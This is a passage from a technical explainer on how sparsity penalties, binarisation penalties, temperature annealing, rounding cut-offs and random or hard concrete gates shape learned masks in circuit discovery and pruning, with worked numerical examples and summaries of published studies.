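$$m = 1 - \frac{\lambda}{2a}.$$

With $a = 1$, two values of $\lambda$ give the following results.

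| | $\lambda = 0.4$ | $\lambda = 1.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost of keeping ($m = 1$) | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Total cost of removing ($m = 0$) | 1 | 1 |
| Where L1 leaves the gate | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Total cost at that value | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Task loss at that value | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Gate after rounding at 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Task loss after rounding | 0 | 1 |

In both cases the half-closed gate has a lower loss than either binary choice, so training keeps it half-closed. The gate reaches exactly 0 only when $\lambda \ge 2a$, twice the value at which removal becomes worthwhile, and it stays at exactly 1 only when $\lambda = 0$. Rounding still gives the right answer here, because $m$ is above 0.5 exactly when $\lambda < a$.

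That agreement comes from the quadratic loss. If the task loss were $a(1-m)^4$, which also equals $a$ at $m = 0$, the gate would cross 0.5 at $\lambda = a/2$, and rounding would discard components whose removal raises the task loss by up to $2\lambda$. Rounding can also choose the wrong components when they interact. Suppose two components each supply half of what the task needs, so that the task loss is $\big(1 - \tfrac{m_A + m_B}{2}\big)^2$, and let $\lambda = 0.6$. The penalized loss is 1.2 with both components, 0.85 with one and 1 with neither, so keeping one is best. If the two gates start equal, L1 takes both to 0.4. Rounding then removes both components, and the task loss rises from 0.36 to 1.

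With a sigmoid gate, the minimum stays in the same place, but the penalty's gradient with respect to the logit is $\lambda m(1-m)$. This is $0.25\lambda$ at $m = 0.5$ and about $0.01\lambda$ at $m = 0.99$, so under plain gradient descent a gate that starts almost fully open moves very slowly at first. The gate also never reaches exactly 0.

*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment* (2026) uses an L1 term on sigmoid gates in an unusual setting. It trains a matrix $W$ that converts importance scores for the components of a small model into gates for a larger one. The objective is

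$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{intervened}}) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|V_L|}\sum_{j} m_j,$$

where $P_{\text{clean}}$ is the larger model's normal output distribution, $P_{\text{intervened}}$ is its output with the gates applied, and $|V_L|$ is its number of heads and MLP layers. The gradient of the penalty goes to $W$, so it can't lower one gate without affecting others.

This study ranks components by score and measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes. Because it doesn't round the gates, it avoids much of the damage from half-closed ones. In the one-gate example, $1 - \lambda/(2a)$ rises with $a$, so L1 shrinks the gates but keeps more important components ahead of less important ones. Only components with $a \le \lambda/2$ tie, at 0. The shrinkage therefore does little harm to a ranking, at least when components act independently.

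### The ℓ0.5 penalty

The $\ell_{0.5}$ penalty adds up the square roots of the gates, $\lambda \sum_i \sqrt{m_i}$. The square root rises steeply from 0 and then flattens, so it lies closer to the count of nonzero gates than L1 does. Its slope is $\lambda/(2\sqrt{m})$, which is $0.5\lambda$ at a fully open gate, $\lambda$ at $m = 0.25$, $5\lambda$ at $m = 0.01$ and $50\lambda$ at $m = 0.0001$.

Because this slope has no upper limit, no finite task gradient can lift a gate off 0. In the one-gate example the task loss pulls upwards with a force of at most $2a$, and close enough to 0 the penalty always exceeds that. A gate that gets there rarely returns, even if other gates have since closed and the component has become important. (Code also needs some safeguard at exactly 0, such as a small constant under the root, because the slope there is infinite.)

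At $m = 1$, the penalty still pulls the gate down with force $\lambda/2$, while the quadratic task loss is flat, so the gate settles somewhat below 1. With $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, an open gate settles at 0.89, compared with 0.8 under L1. As $\lambda$ rises from 0 to about $1.09a$, the best value of $m$ falls from 1 to two thirds, and then jumps to 0.

Gradient descent can miss the jump because it follows only the local slope. At $\lambda = 1.4$ the best choice is to remove the component, but a gate that starts open stops at a local minimum at 0.51, which rounds to 1. A gate that starts below about 0.18 closes. So with this penalty the result depends on the gate's starting value, unlike with L1 in the one-gate example.

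Davies and colleagues penalize replaced components, so their penalty acts on $1 - m_i$ and is steepest at $m_i = 1$. This explains why the roughly 1,630 components they don't replace would have gates at exactly 1. It doesn't explain the ten gates at 0, where the penalty still pushes towards 1 with a gradient of magnitude $\lambda/2$, or 0.015. The task loss probably keeps those gates clamped at 0, because a logit difference need not flatten out as a gate closes and so can keep pushing the gate towards 0.

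### A penalty linear in the gate logit

Another option is to penalize the gate logits directly, with the term $\lambda \sum_i s_i$. Its gradient with respect to every logit is $\lambda$, whatever the gate's value, so it doesn't shrink near 0 and 1 as it does when L1 acts through a sigmoid.

*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) used this penalty to look for separate modules in small trained networks, with a random binary gate on every weight. Each weight starts with a 0.9 probability of being kept, which is a logit of about 2.2. If a weight isn't needed for the task, only the penalty acts on its logit, which falls steadily. The final mask drops the weight if its logit has fallen below 0 by the end of training, which depends on the length of training as well as on $\lambda$.

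The penalty has no lower limit because the logit has none, so training can always lower the objective by pushing a closed gate's logit further down. Nam and colleagues use the same kind of penalty for their two opposite pressures on attention heads, and clip the logit so that the likelihood loss still dominates. They call it an L1 penalty, but it behaves differently from the sum of the gates.

The one-gate example shows how differently. The condition for the gate to stop moving is now

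$$2a\,m(1-m)^2 = \lambda,$$

and the left side never exceeds $8a/27$, or about $0.3a$. With $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, nothing stops the gate from closing, although L1 with the same $\lambda$ leaves it at 0.8. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a gate that starts above 0.06 settles at 0.74, and one that starts lower closes. The $\lambda$ here is a price per unit of logit, so there is no reason for it to match the cost of keeping a component.

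### Fixing the sparsity instead of the price

All of these penalties need a value of $\lambda$, and the size of the circuit comes out as a result. Bhaskar and colleagues reverse this by asking for the most faithful circuit that removes at least a given fraction of the edges. Let $s$, without a subscript, be the fraction currently removed and $t$ the target. They add to the KL loss the term

$$\lambda_1 (t - s) + \lambda_2 (t - s)^2.$$

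If $s$ is one minus the average gate, the slope of this term with respect to any one gate is

$$\frac{\lambda_1 + 2\lambda_2 (t - s)}{n}.$$

The penalty pushes every gate equally, as L1 does, but the push changes during training. The optimiser adjusts the gates to lower the objective and adjusts $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to raise it, which is called gradient ascent. The slope for $\lambda_1$ is $t - s$, so $\lambda_1$ rises when the mask keeps too many edges and falls when it keeps too few. The slope for $\lambda_2$ is $(t-s)^2$, which is never negative, so gradient ascent never lowers $\lambda_2$.

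The penalty includes a linear term because the quadratic term weakens as the mask approaches its target. Suppose the task loss rises by 0.5 per unit of extra sparsity and $\lambda_2$ is fixed at 5. The quadratic term alone balances the task loss when $10(t - s) = 0.5$, which leaves the mask 0.05 short of the target. An adjustable $\lambda_1$ keeps growing until the gap closes. Bhaskar and colleagues saw sparsity trail the target by a similar constant gap, and say that $\lambda_1$ prevents this by encouraging the mask to overshoot.

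In practice they often set the target $t$ higher than any mask can reach. Removing every edge gives $s = 1$, yet they used targets of up to 1.1 for GPT-2 Small and 1.2 for CodeLlama-13B, because runs usually stop a little below $t$. The CodeLlama circuits ended at 99.96% and 99.97% sparsity. When $t$ is above 1, $s$ can never reach it, so the penalty on remaining edges keeps growing until training ends. The circuit's final size then depends on the number of steps and on how fast the multipliers grow, and $t$ no longer specifies it.

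The method still needs tuning. Bhaskar and colleagues also tested it on small transformers compiled from known programs, where they fixed $\lambda_1$ at 0 and trained only $\lambda_2$. For a program that reverses a list, they found it easy to apply too little pressure or too much, and solved this by lengthening the run to 6,000 steps. The learning rate for the multiplier was 0.001 there, compared with 0.8 for most of the GPT-2 runs. In early versions, a sparsity target wasn't enough to reach high sparsity, so they gave each component a second gate that multiplies the gates on all its outgoing edges, which lets the method remove many edges at once by closing one gate.

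### Capping the rise in task loss

The opposite constraint fixes how much worse the masked network may be and removes as many components as that allows. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) states its limit in terms of perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. If perplexity may grow by at most a factor $r$, the loss may rise by at most $\log r$. The objective is

$$\max\big(0,\; L_{\text{masked}} - L_{\text{full}} - \log r\big) + \lambda \sum_i m_i,$$

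with sigmoid gates in the penalty and their rounded values in the network itself.

While the masked network's loss is within the limit, the first term is zero and has no gradient, so only the penalty acts and gates close. Once the loss exceeds the limit, the full task gradient returns and reopens the gates that matter most. An ordinary task loss penalizes every increase, even one the researcher would accept, and rewards every improvement. Here, lowering the loss below the limit only makes room to remove more heads.

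The study sets $r = 1.00$, which allows no rise, and $\lambda = 10^{-4}$. A small $\lambda$ makes the limit nearly strict. For GPT-2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2 Small, the mask removes 729 of 1,200 heads, which lowers the penalty by about 0.073. A mask that minimised the objective could therefore exceed the limit by at most 0.073, or about 8% in perplexity, because otherwise keeping every head would give a lower objective.

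Even a zero allowance let the mask remove many heads, because some heads were making the model worse at this benchmark. On WikiText-103, a dataset of Wikipedia text, removing the 729 heads lowered GPT-2-XL's perplexity from 10.08 to 9.16, while removing the same number at random raised it to 146.82.

The limit applies to the training batches, however, and may not hold on new text. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, perplexity rose by about 1% in two of the three models. The number of heads that remain also depends on chance as well as on $r$ and $\lambda$, because the study keeps the mask from the training step with the lowest ratio of masked to original loss on its batch, and each batch has only eight sequences.

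### Choosing λ

Researchers usually try several values of $\lambda$ and plot task performance against the number of components kept. A good circuit often lies near the bend in this curve, where performance starts to fall much faster as more components are removed. Davies and colleagues plotted test accuracy against the number of components replaced and found that about ten was the smallest number that did well on both of their tests. With fewer, the answer often didn't reflect the new value of $x$, presumably because the mask had left out some of the heads that copy it. Accuracy dropped in the same way when they used the same masks on multiplication, which the masks weren't trained on, so the bend isn't specific to the training problems.

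Circuits at the sparsest end of the curve can be inaccurate. Bhaskar and colleagues drew a GPT-2 Small circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" that omits 99.79% of the edges and gives the right pronoun only 55% of the time. They picked it because denser, more accurate circuits had too many edges to draw. Readers therefore learn little from a circuit diagram unless they also know where the circuit lies on the curve.

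A sweep over $\lambda$ can also skip some circuit sizes. Suppose the best circuits with 5, 10 and 15 components have task losses of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2. Ten components beat fifteen only if $5\lambda > 0.7$, and beat five only if $5\lambda < 0.1$. No $\lambda$ satisfies both, so as $\lambda$ increases the best circuit jumps from fifteen components to five. This pattern arises when several components are useful only together. A sparsity target can still produce a ten-component circuit, because its quadratic term penalises circuits both larger and smaller than the target.

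A value of $\lambda$ that works in one study is a poor guide to the right value for another, because the penalty's effect depends on the scale of the task loss. In the one-gate example only the ratio $\lambda/a$ matters, so doubling the task loss has the same effect as halving $\lambda$. Switching from KL divergence to a logit difference changes the scale of the loss, and so does summing the loss over examples instead of averaging it. Nam and colleagues write their likelihood loss as a sum over the dataset. If this is implemented as written, doubling the number of examples would halve the strength of the penalty relative to the task loss.

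With the same objective and settings, the number of heads kept still varies across models and benchmarks. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* used $r = 1.00$ and $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ throughout.

| Model | Total heads | Kept for WikiText-103 | Kept for LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 1,200 | 471 (39%) | 642 (54%) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 628 (61%) | 775 (76%) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 650 (63%) | 780 (76%) |

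Every model kept more heads for LAMBADA than for the other benchmark, and GPT-2-XL kept a smaller share of its heads than the Pythia models on both. The selection rule adds noise to these counts, but the differences are large enough that they are probably not all due to chance.

Normalisation causes a less visible problem. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* sums its gates, so each fully open gate adds $\lambda$ to the loss. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment* averages them over the $n$ components, so each adds $\lambda/n$, and its larger models have between 364 and 1,056 components. For a model with 1,200 heads, a weight of $10^{-4}$ on the sum equals a weight of 0.12 on the mean. Copying the $10^{-4}$ into an objective that uses the mean would make the penalty 1,200 times weaker, and it would barely push most gates to close.

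Neither summing nor averaging the penalty over components lets a researcher reliably reuse the same $\lambda$ on models of different sizes. A sum gives the same penalty for keeping ten heads in a small model as in a large one, whereas a mean gives the same penalty for keeping 10% of the heads. The better choice depends on whether a larger model uses more components for the same task, which a researcher usually doesn't know before running the search.

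## Pushing mask values to 0 or 1

Many questions require a binary mask. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) asked whether a language model uses different heads and neurons to recall the same fact in different question formats. They trained one mask per fact and format, and barred each new mask from using components that earlier masks had selected. This rule would be meaningless with a gate at 0.4, because a component must be either barred or allowed. On a dataset of countries' official languages, switching off a selected set cut accuracy on its own fact and format by 29% to 89%, while other results changed by at most 8%.

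### The rounding gap

For a soft mask $m$ and its rounded version $\hat m$, the rounding gap is

$$G = L_{\text{task}}(\hat m) - L_{\text{task}}(m).$$

To measure how much rounding changes the loss, the researcher runs the soft and rounded masks on the same held-out examples with the same replacement values. A difference of 0.1 is hard to interpret alone, so it helps to compare it with the soft mask's loss and with the loss when every component is replaced. It also helps to report how many gates are between, say, 0.1 and 0.9, because only those change much when rounded.

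Under an L1 penalty, part of the gap is predictable. Once training has converged, every gate strictly between 0 and 1 has a task slope of exactly $-\lambda$, since otherwise the gate would still be moving. Expanding the task loss around the soft mask then gives

$$G \approx \lambda\Big(\sum_i m_i - \sum_i \hat m_i\Big) + \tfrac12\, \Delta^{\top} H \Delta,$$

where $\Delta = \hat m - m$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the task loss with respect to the gates. If rounding deletes fifty gates at 0.4, the first term is $20\lambda$. The sparsity penalty falls by the same $20\lambda$, so to first order the full objective doesn't change at all. What rounding really costs or saves depends on the second term, which contains the curvature of the loss and the interactions between components.

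In the L1 example, two components each supply half of what the task needs, and both mask values ended at 0.4 with $\lambda = 0.6$. The first term predicts a gap of 0.48, but the actual gap is 0.64. The other 0.16 comes from curvature.

### Penalties on intermediate values

The direct remedy is a binarisation penalty, which in its usual form is

$$\mu \sum_i m_i (1 - m_i), \qquad \text{with slope } \mu(1 - 2m_i) \text{ for gate } i.$$

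The penalty's slope is positive below 0.5 and negative above it, so gradient descent lowers gates that are below 0.5 and raises those that are above. At exactly 0.5 the slope is zero, and the penalty doesn't move the gate. The slope doesn't depend on the task loss, so the penalty moves each gate toward whichever of 0 or 1 is closer, whether or not the gate's current value reflects the component's importance.

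The penalty's second derivative is $-2\mu$, so the penalty is concave, with its lowest values at 0 and 1. Adding it to the task loss can therefore create a local minimum at each of these values. If the sparsity penalty is L1 and $2\mu$ is everywhere greater than the second derivative of the task loss with respect to a gate, that gate can't settle between 0 and 1.

The one-gate example from the discussion of L1 shows both the benefit and the danger. The objective is now

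$$a(1-m)^2 + \lambda m + \mu m(1-m),$$

where $a$ is the cost of removing the component. The table gives the gate's final value for three cases, starting anywhere strictly between 0 and 1.

| $\mu$ | Worth keeping ($a = 1$, $\lambda = 0.4$) | Not worth its price ($a = 1$, $\lambda = 1.4$) | Useless ($a = 0$, $\lambda = 0.4$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.17 | 0 |
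| 1.2 | 1 | 0 | 1 if it starts above 0.67, otherwise 0 |
| 2.0 | 1 if it starts above 0.2, otherwise 0 | 1 if it starts above 0.7, otherwise 0 | 1 if it starts above 0.6, otherwise 0 |

A small $\mu$ leaves some gates between 0 and 1, while a large $\mu$ pushes every gate to 0 or 1 based on its starting value. The last column is the most worrying because many masks start with their gates close to 1. With $\mu = 1.2$, a component that does nothing for the task stays in the circuit if its gate starts at 0.9. This is one reason to delay the penalty until the task loss has separated the gates of useful components from the rest.

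For this particular loss, the ideal setting is $\mu = \lambda$. The objective then simplifies to $\lambda + (a - \lambda)(1-m)^2$, so the gate correctly goes to 1 when $a > \lambda$ and to 0 when $a < \lambda$. This doesn't carry over to other losses. With $a(1-m)^4$, $a = 1$ and $\mu = \lambda = 0.4$, the gate stops at 0.55. Tuning the ratio $\mu/\lambda$ still makes more sense than tuning $\mu$ alone, because the ratio determines whether a useless component can get stuck open. Under L1, that can happen only when $\mu > \lambda$.

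The penalty can also correct a mistake caused by rounding. With the two half-sufficient components, L1 and rounding delete both when keeping one is best. If $\mu = 0.2$, equal gates balance at 0.33, but this balance is unstable, so any small difference between them grows until one gate reaches 1 and the other 0. That is the best binary mask, although which component is kept depends on an arbitrary initial difference.

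Entropy is the main alternative:

$$-\mu \sum_i \big[ m_i \ln m_i + (1-m_i)\ln(1-m_i) \big], \qquad \text{with slope } \mu \ln\frac{1-m_i}{m_i}.$$

The entropy penalty has the same shape as $m(1-m)$ but is steeper. Its slope is $-2.2\mu$ at $m = 0.9$ and $-4.6\mu$ at $m = 0.99$, compared with $-0.8\mu$ and $-0.98\mu$ for $m(1-m)$. The entropy slope grows without bound as $m$ approaches 0 or 1, so if the optimiser changes the gate directly, no finite task gradient can pull the gate back once it is close enough to either end. With a sigmoid gate, the slope with respect to the gate logit stays bounded, because it includes the factor $m(1-m)$, which shrinks faster than the logarithm grows.

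Two efficiency papers write out the penalties in full, and both combine them with other devices. In *Timestep-Aware Block Masking for Efficient Diffusion Model Inference*, He, Gao and colleagues (2026) try to speed up image generators that run the same network many times. For each block and each run, a gate chooses between computing the block's output and reusing the one from the previous run. The network is frozen and the gate blends the two options linearly, so the set-up closely resembles a circuit search with the old output as the replacement value. The objective adds an L1 term and an $m(1-m)$ term to the error in the final features. At steps where the features change little, He and colleagues multiply both weights by the same factor, which is at most two, so $\mu/\lambda$ stays constant.

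Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SPAR*, shrank a robot-control model by masking its internal dimensions while also training its weights. They combine the entropy penalty with a term that rewards distance from 0.5,

$$\lambda_3\Big(0.5 - \sum_i |m_i - 0.5|\Big).$$

The slope of this term is $-\lambda_3$ above 0.5 and $+\lambda_3$ below, so it pushes a gate at 0.51 as hard as one at 0.99. The other two penalties hardly push gates near the middle, where rounding causes the most error. A constant push there moves undecided gates toward 0 or 1 quickly, but on very little evidence. Another term in the objective holds the sum of the gates to a target, and by step 3,000 the sums for both masks were within 0.05% of their targets. This doesn't show that the masks were binary, because a sum of 224 could come from 224 open gates or from 448 half-open ones.

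### Lowering the temperature

Temperature annealing changes the gate's formula but not the objective. The gate is $m = \sigma(s/T)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, $s$ is the gate logit and $T$ is the temperature. Training starts at a high temperature, such as $T = 1$, and lowers it step by step. As $T$ falls, the gate for any fixed nonzero logit moves towards 0 or 1. For example, a logit of 0.5 gives a gate of 0.62 at $T = 1$ and 0.993 at $T = 0.1$.

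The gradient changes too. The slope of the gate with respect to its logit is

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial s} = \frac{m(1-m)}{T}.$$

Cooling makes this slope larger for gates near 0.5 and almost zero for the rest. At $T = 0.005$, a gate with a logit of 0 has a slope of 50, while one with a logit of 0.1 has a slope of about $4 \times 10^{-7}$ and is effectively frozen. Annealing therefore fixes the gates far from 0.5 first, while the optimiser can still change those near it. Cooling too fast freezes gates before training on the task loss has determined whether they should be 0 or 1.

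A low temperature does not force gates to be binary, because the sigmoid can produce every value between 0 and 1 at any temperature above 0. A gate value of 0.8 requires a logit of 1.39 at $T = 1$, 0.139 at $T = 0.1$ and 0.007 at $T = 0.005$. If the objective is minimised at 0.8, as it is with L1 in the one-gate example with $\lambda = 0.4$, gradient descent can keep adjusting the logit to match for a while as the temperature falls.

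The step size eventually stops it. In that example, the curvature of the objective with respect to the logit is $2(0.16/T)^2$, and plain gradient descent is stable only while the learning rate times the curvature stays below 2. With a learning rate of 0.01, it becomes unstable once $T$ drops below 0.016. The updates then overshoot, and the gate can jump to a flat part of the sigmoid and stay there. Whether annealing yields a binary mask therefore depends on the learning rate as well as the final temperature. Whether an overshooting gate ends up near 0 or 1 may have little to do with the component's importance.

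Studies differ a lot in how far they lower the temperature $T$. The 2026 work on language model introspection lowers it geometrically from 1.0 to 0.1, where a logit of 0.05 still gives a gate of only 0.62. This temperature is low enough because a separate rule makes the mask binary in the forward pass. Zheng, Fang and colleagues also end at the equivalent of $T = 0.1$, with a linear schedule for $1/T$, and rely on their penalties to push the remaining gates toward 0 or 1.

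### Continuous sparsification

Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019), in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, built a complete pruning method around annealing. They write the gate as $\sigma(\beta s)$ with $\beta = 1/T$ and minimise

$$L\big(\sigma(\beta s) \odot w\big) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\beta s_i),$$

where $w$ is the vector of network weights and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The weights train together with the mask. Over $N$ steps, $\beta$ grows exponentially from 1 to a final value,

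$$\beta_t = \beta_{\max}^{\,t/N},$$

so $\beta_{\max}$ is the only number in the schedule that needs tuning. With $\beta_{\max} = 200$, a logit that stays at 0.05 gives a gate of 0.51 at the start, 0.67 halfway, 0.93 after three quarters of training and 0.99995 at the end.

As $\beta$ grows, each gate with a fixed logit approaches 0 or 1, so the L1 term approaches a count of the kept weights. The method thus gradually turns a smooth problem into the discrete one. At the end, Savarese and colleagues discard the sigmoid and keep every weight with $s_i > 0$, which guarantees a binary mask. They found that $\beta_{\max} = 500$ would make the sigmoid binary in 32-bit arithmetic even without this step, but they recommend 150 to 200 because the mask stops learning earlier at higher values.

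Continuous sparsification uses a deterministic gate partly because random gates have a similar rounding gap. Training samples a new mask at each step, but the finished network needs a single fixed one. In tests of continuous sparsification, converting the random gates of Louizos and colleagues into a fixed mask in the recommended way gave accuracy close to guessing at more than 90% sparsity. Sampling several masks and keeping the best one helped greatly. On ResNet-20, a small image classifier, continuous sparsification removed 94.4% of the weights while staying within two percentage points of the original accuracy. Within the same limit, the best of the other methods removed 86.0%, and the random gates removed 13.6%.

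Interpretability researchers then applied the method to frozen networks. *Break It Down* (2023) and *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) both used it to train masks over a model's weights. The second set $\beta_{\max} = 200$, started the logits at 0 and trained for 90 epochs. By 2026 the combination of an annealed sigmoid and L1 was common enough that *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) used a simple version as a baseline, and its own method was better at locating circuits.

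### Circuit Compositions

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, moved the gates from weights to activations, turning continuous sparsification into a way to search for circuits. To see whether related operations use related circuits, they trained a transformer with 58 million parameters on ten string-editing operations, such as copying a sequence, reversing it or swapping its first and last symbols.

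The model has six encoder and six decoder layers, with 30 attention and feed-forward modules between them. Each entry of a module's 512-number output has its own gate, which makes 15,360 gates. (Mondorf and colleagues call these entries neurons, although they come after the point where the hidden units of an MLP would be masked.) With the network frozen, they minimise

$$L_{\text{CE}}(m) + \lambda \sum_i m_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(\beta s_i),$$

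where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy between the full model's output distribution and the circuit's. If the full model's probabilities are the target, this differs from the KL divergence only by a constant, so the gradients are the same. The replacement value is an activation's mean over examples of the operation, and a second set of runs uses zero. After each pass over the data $\beta$ increases exponentially, and the final mask keeps every activation with $s_i > 0$.

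The learning rate, $\lambda$, the starting logit and $\beta_{\max}$ for each operation came from a random search. All six operations on a single string had the same settings: a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, $\lambda = 10^{-4}$, logits starting at 0.05, $\beta_{\max} = 200$ and 500 passes. The four operations on two strings needed different ones, with $\beta_{\max}$ between 100 and 300.

Mondorf and colleagues score faithfulness from 0 to 1, where 1 means the circuit's output distribution is identical to the model's. The single-string circuits scored above 0.94 on their own operations, and the two-string circuits between 0.90 and 0.99. The largest circuit, for putting the second string before the first, kept 39% of the activations. These scores are for binary masks, so they already include any loss of faithfulness from rounding. A sweep over $\lambda$ shows how faithfulness varies with circuit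 size.

| $\lambda$ | Copy: faithfulness | Copy: activations kept | Repeat: faithfulness | Repeat: activations kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 0.228 | 2.2% | 0.106 | 1.7% |
| $10^{-3}$ | 0.833 | 10.5% | 0.734 | 13.5% |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.943 | 13.3% | 0.951 | 19.9% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.992 | 16.2% | 0.982 | 32.4% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.999 | 29.8% | 0.994 | 64.8% |

Going from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$ roughly doubles the size of both circuits and raises faithfulness by about 0.01. A researcher who reported only the most faithful circuit for "repeat" would conclude that the operation uses two thirds of the network.

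Binary masks also let Mondorf and colleagues combine circuits using set operations. Neither the "repeat" circuit nor the "reverse" circuit can perform "echo", which copies a sequence and doubles its last symbol, but their union got 78% of the echo examples right. On plain copying, however, the union got only 80% right, compared with 90% for the "repeat" circuit alone.

Two checks tested whether the masks can be trusted. On four tiny transformers compiled from known programs, the method reproduced the compiled model's behaviour and found the right neurons, but this test is easy because the models' residual streams have only 15 to 74 entries. On the trained model, five runs with different random seeds gave exactly the same circuit for one of the operations. This agreement is impressive for thousands of gates, but every gate in a run starts from the same logit, so the seeds changed little besides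 the order of the data. Changing the replacement value had a larger effect, as means and zeros gave circuits of similar size that often contained different activations.

### Choosing a cut-off

Rounding after training needs a rule for which gates become 1. The most common is a fixed cut-off at 0.5, which for a sigmoid gate is the same as keeping every component with a positive logit, whatever the temperature. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* applies this rule to its attention heads after training with random gates. Other cut-offs do depend on temperature. A cut-off $c$ keeps the components with

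$$s_i > T \ln\frac{c}{1-c},$$

so a cut-off of 0.9 requires a logit above 2.2 at $T = 1$ but only 0.22 at $T = 0.1$.

A top-$k$ rule keeps the $k$ largest gates. This fixes the circuit's size, which makes circuits easy to compare, and it works even when L1 has shrunk every gate below 0.5. But $k$ may not match the number of gates that end training near 1. If $k$ is ten, the rule drops two of these gates when there are twelve, and adds four that training had nearly closed when there are only six. The introspection study avoids this mismatch by applying its top-$k$ rule during training, so the loss is always computed with exactly $k$ heads.

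The cut-off matters more when more gates lie near it. Suppose six gates end at 0.97, 0.95, 0.55, 0.48, 0.45 and 0.03. A cut-off of 0.6 keeps two components, 0.5 keeps three and 0.4 keeps five. If the middle three had ended at 0.99, 0.02 and 0.01, all three cut-offs would give the same circuit. Rounding at several cut-offs and comparing the results takes a few forward passes and no further training.

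Published reports disagree about how serious the problem is. *PASS* (Ding, Jawahar and Lakshmanan, 2024), a paper on pruning attention heads for speed, describes earlier methods as highly sensitive to the threshold and says this can limit the pruned network's performance. It proposes training towards a sparsity target instead. *SafeSeek* (2026), which searches for the components responsible for a language model's safety behaviour, also criticises rounding because it makes the tested network differ from the trained one. Davies and colleagues, in contrast, saw little effect, though they give no figures.

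The difference in penalties probably explains much of this. The square root in Davies and colleagues' $\ell_{0.5}$ penalty is concave, like $m(1-m)$, so it penalizes replaced components, as L1 does, but also discourages intermediate values. Their clamped gates can also reach exactly 0 and 1, while a sigmoid gate trained with L1 only gets close.

A penalty that is linear in the gate logit can also push the gates of unimportant components toward 0 or 1. When Nam and colleagues apply it in both directions, the gates that drift under the penalty alone end up nearly binary. The rounding gap is then small even though the values of those gates carry no information about the task, so a small gap is weak evidence that a mask has found the right components.

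### Comparing the three devices

Researchers often combine these devices, because they fail in different ways.

| Device | What the researcher has to set | What it guarantees | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binarisation penalty | $\mu$, and when to switch it on | No minimum at an intermediate value, if $\mu$ is large enough relative to the curvature of the task loss | Starting values decide which components stay |
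| Temperature annealing | Final temperature and cooling schedule | Binary gates only in the limit $T \to 0$, for fixed nonzero logits | Gates freeze early, or stay intermediate if cooling stops too soon |
| Rounding after training | The cut-off, or $k$ | A binary mask every time, and an exact size with top-$k$ | The task loss can rise by any amount |

Neither the penalty nor annealing changes the objective's value for a mask that is already binary, so neither changes which binary mask is best. They affect only the path that training takes and where it can stop. Both also push gates toward 0 or 1 during training, so when one gate closes, the loss gradients for the others change and a substitute can open. Rounding happens after the last update, when other gates can no longer compensate, so it works best on a mask that is already nearly binary, which is how Mondorf and colleagues use it.

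## Random gates and hard gates

The methods described so far allow half-closed gates during training and include steps meant to eliminate them. Two other families of methods use exact zeros and ones in the forward pass during training. The first samples each gate from a distribution that often gives exactly 0 or 1. The second uses a binary gate and, in the backward pass, replaces its zero slope with the slope of a smooth function.

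### Gates as coin flips

Suppose every gate is a coin flip that comes up 1 with probability $p_i$, and training adjusts the probabilities. The objective is then the expected task loss plus $\lambda \sum_i p_i$. In the one-gate example, where removing the component costs $a$, this is

$$a(1-p) + \lambda p,$$

which is a straight line in $p$. Its lowest point is at $p = 1$ if $a > \lambda$ and at $p = 0$ if $a < \lambda$, which is the right decision in both cases. L1 left the same gate at 0.8 or 0.3 because a half-closed component was cheap. A coin flip never produces a half-closed component, so training can't settle on one.

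Coin flips also help with the two components that each supply half of what the task needs. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the slope of the expected objective with respect to $p_A$ is $0.5\,p_B - 0.15$. If the two probabilities stay equal, they settle at 0.3. But the random draws make them differ slightly, and the difference grows until training keeps one component and removes the other, which is the best binary mask.

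The difficulty is the gradient. A flip has no slope with respect to its probability, so ordinary backpropagation stops there. The score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE, avoids backpropagating through the flips by using

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial p_i}\,\mathbb{E}[L] = \mathbb{E}\left[ L(m) \left( \frac{m_i}{p_i} - \frac{1-m_i}{1-p_i} \right) \right].$$

One way to estimate a gate's effect on the loss is to compare the average loss in samples where the gate was open with the average in samples where it was closed. The estimate is correct on average but very noisy, because all the other gates are flipping too. Suppose the other gates make the loss vary with a standard deviation of 1, while gate $i$ changes it by 0.01. At $p_i = 0.5$, it takes about 40,000 samples to bring the typical error down to the size of the effect, even after subtracting the average loss. Li and Janson report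 poor estimates from this approach and also attribute them to noise from the other gates.

### The hard concrete gate

Louizos and colleagues replaced the flip with a random gate that works with backpropagation. For a gate logit $s$ and temperature $T$, each draw takes four steps.

1. Draw $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Turn it into a soft gate, $v = \sigma\big((s + \ln\frac{u}{1-u})/T\big)$.
3. Stretch the result to the interval from −0.1 to 1.1, $\bar v = 1.2\,v - 0.1$.
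4. Clip it, $m = \min(1, \max(0, \bar v))$.

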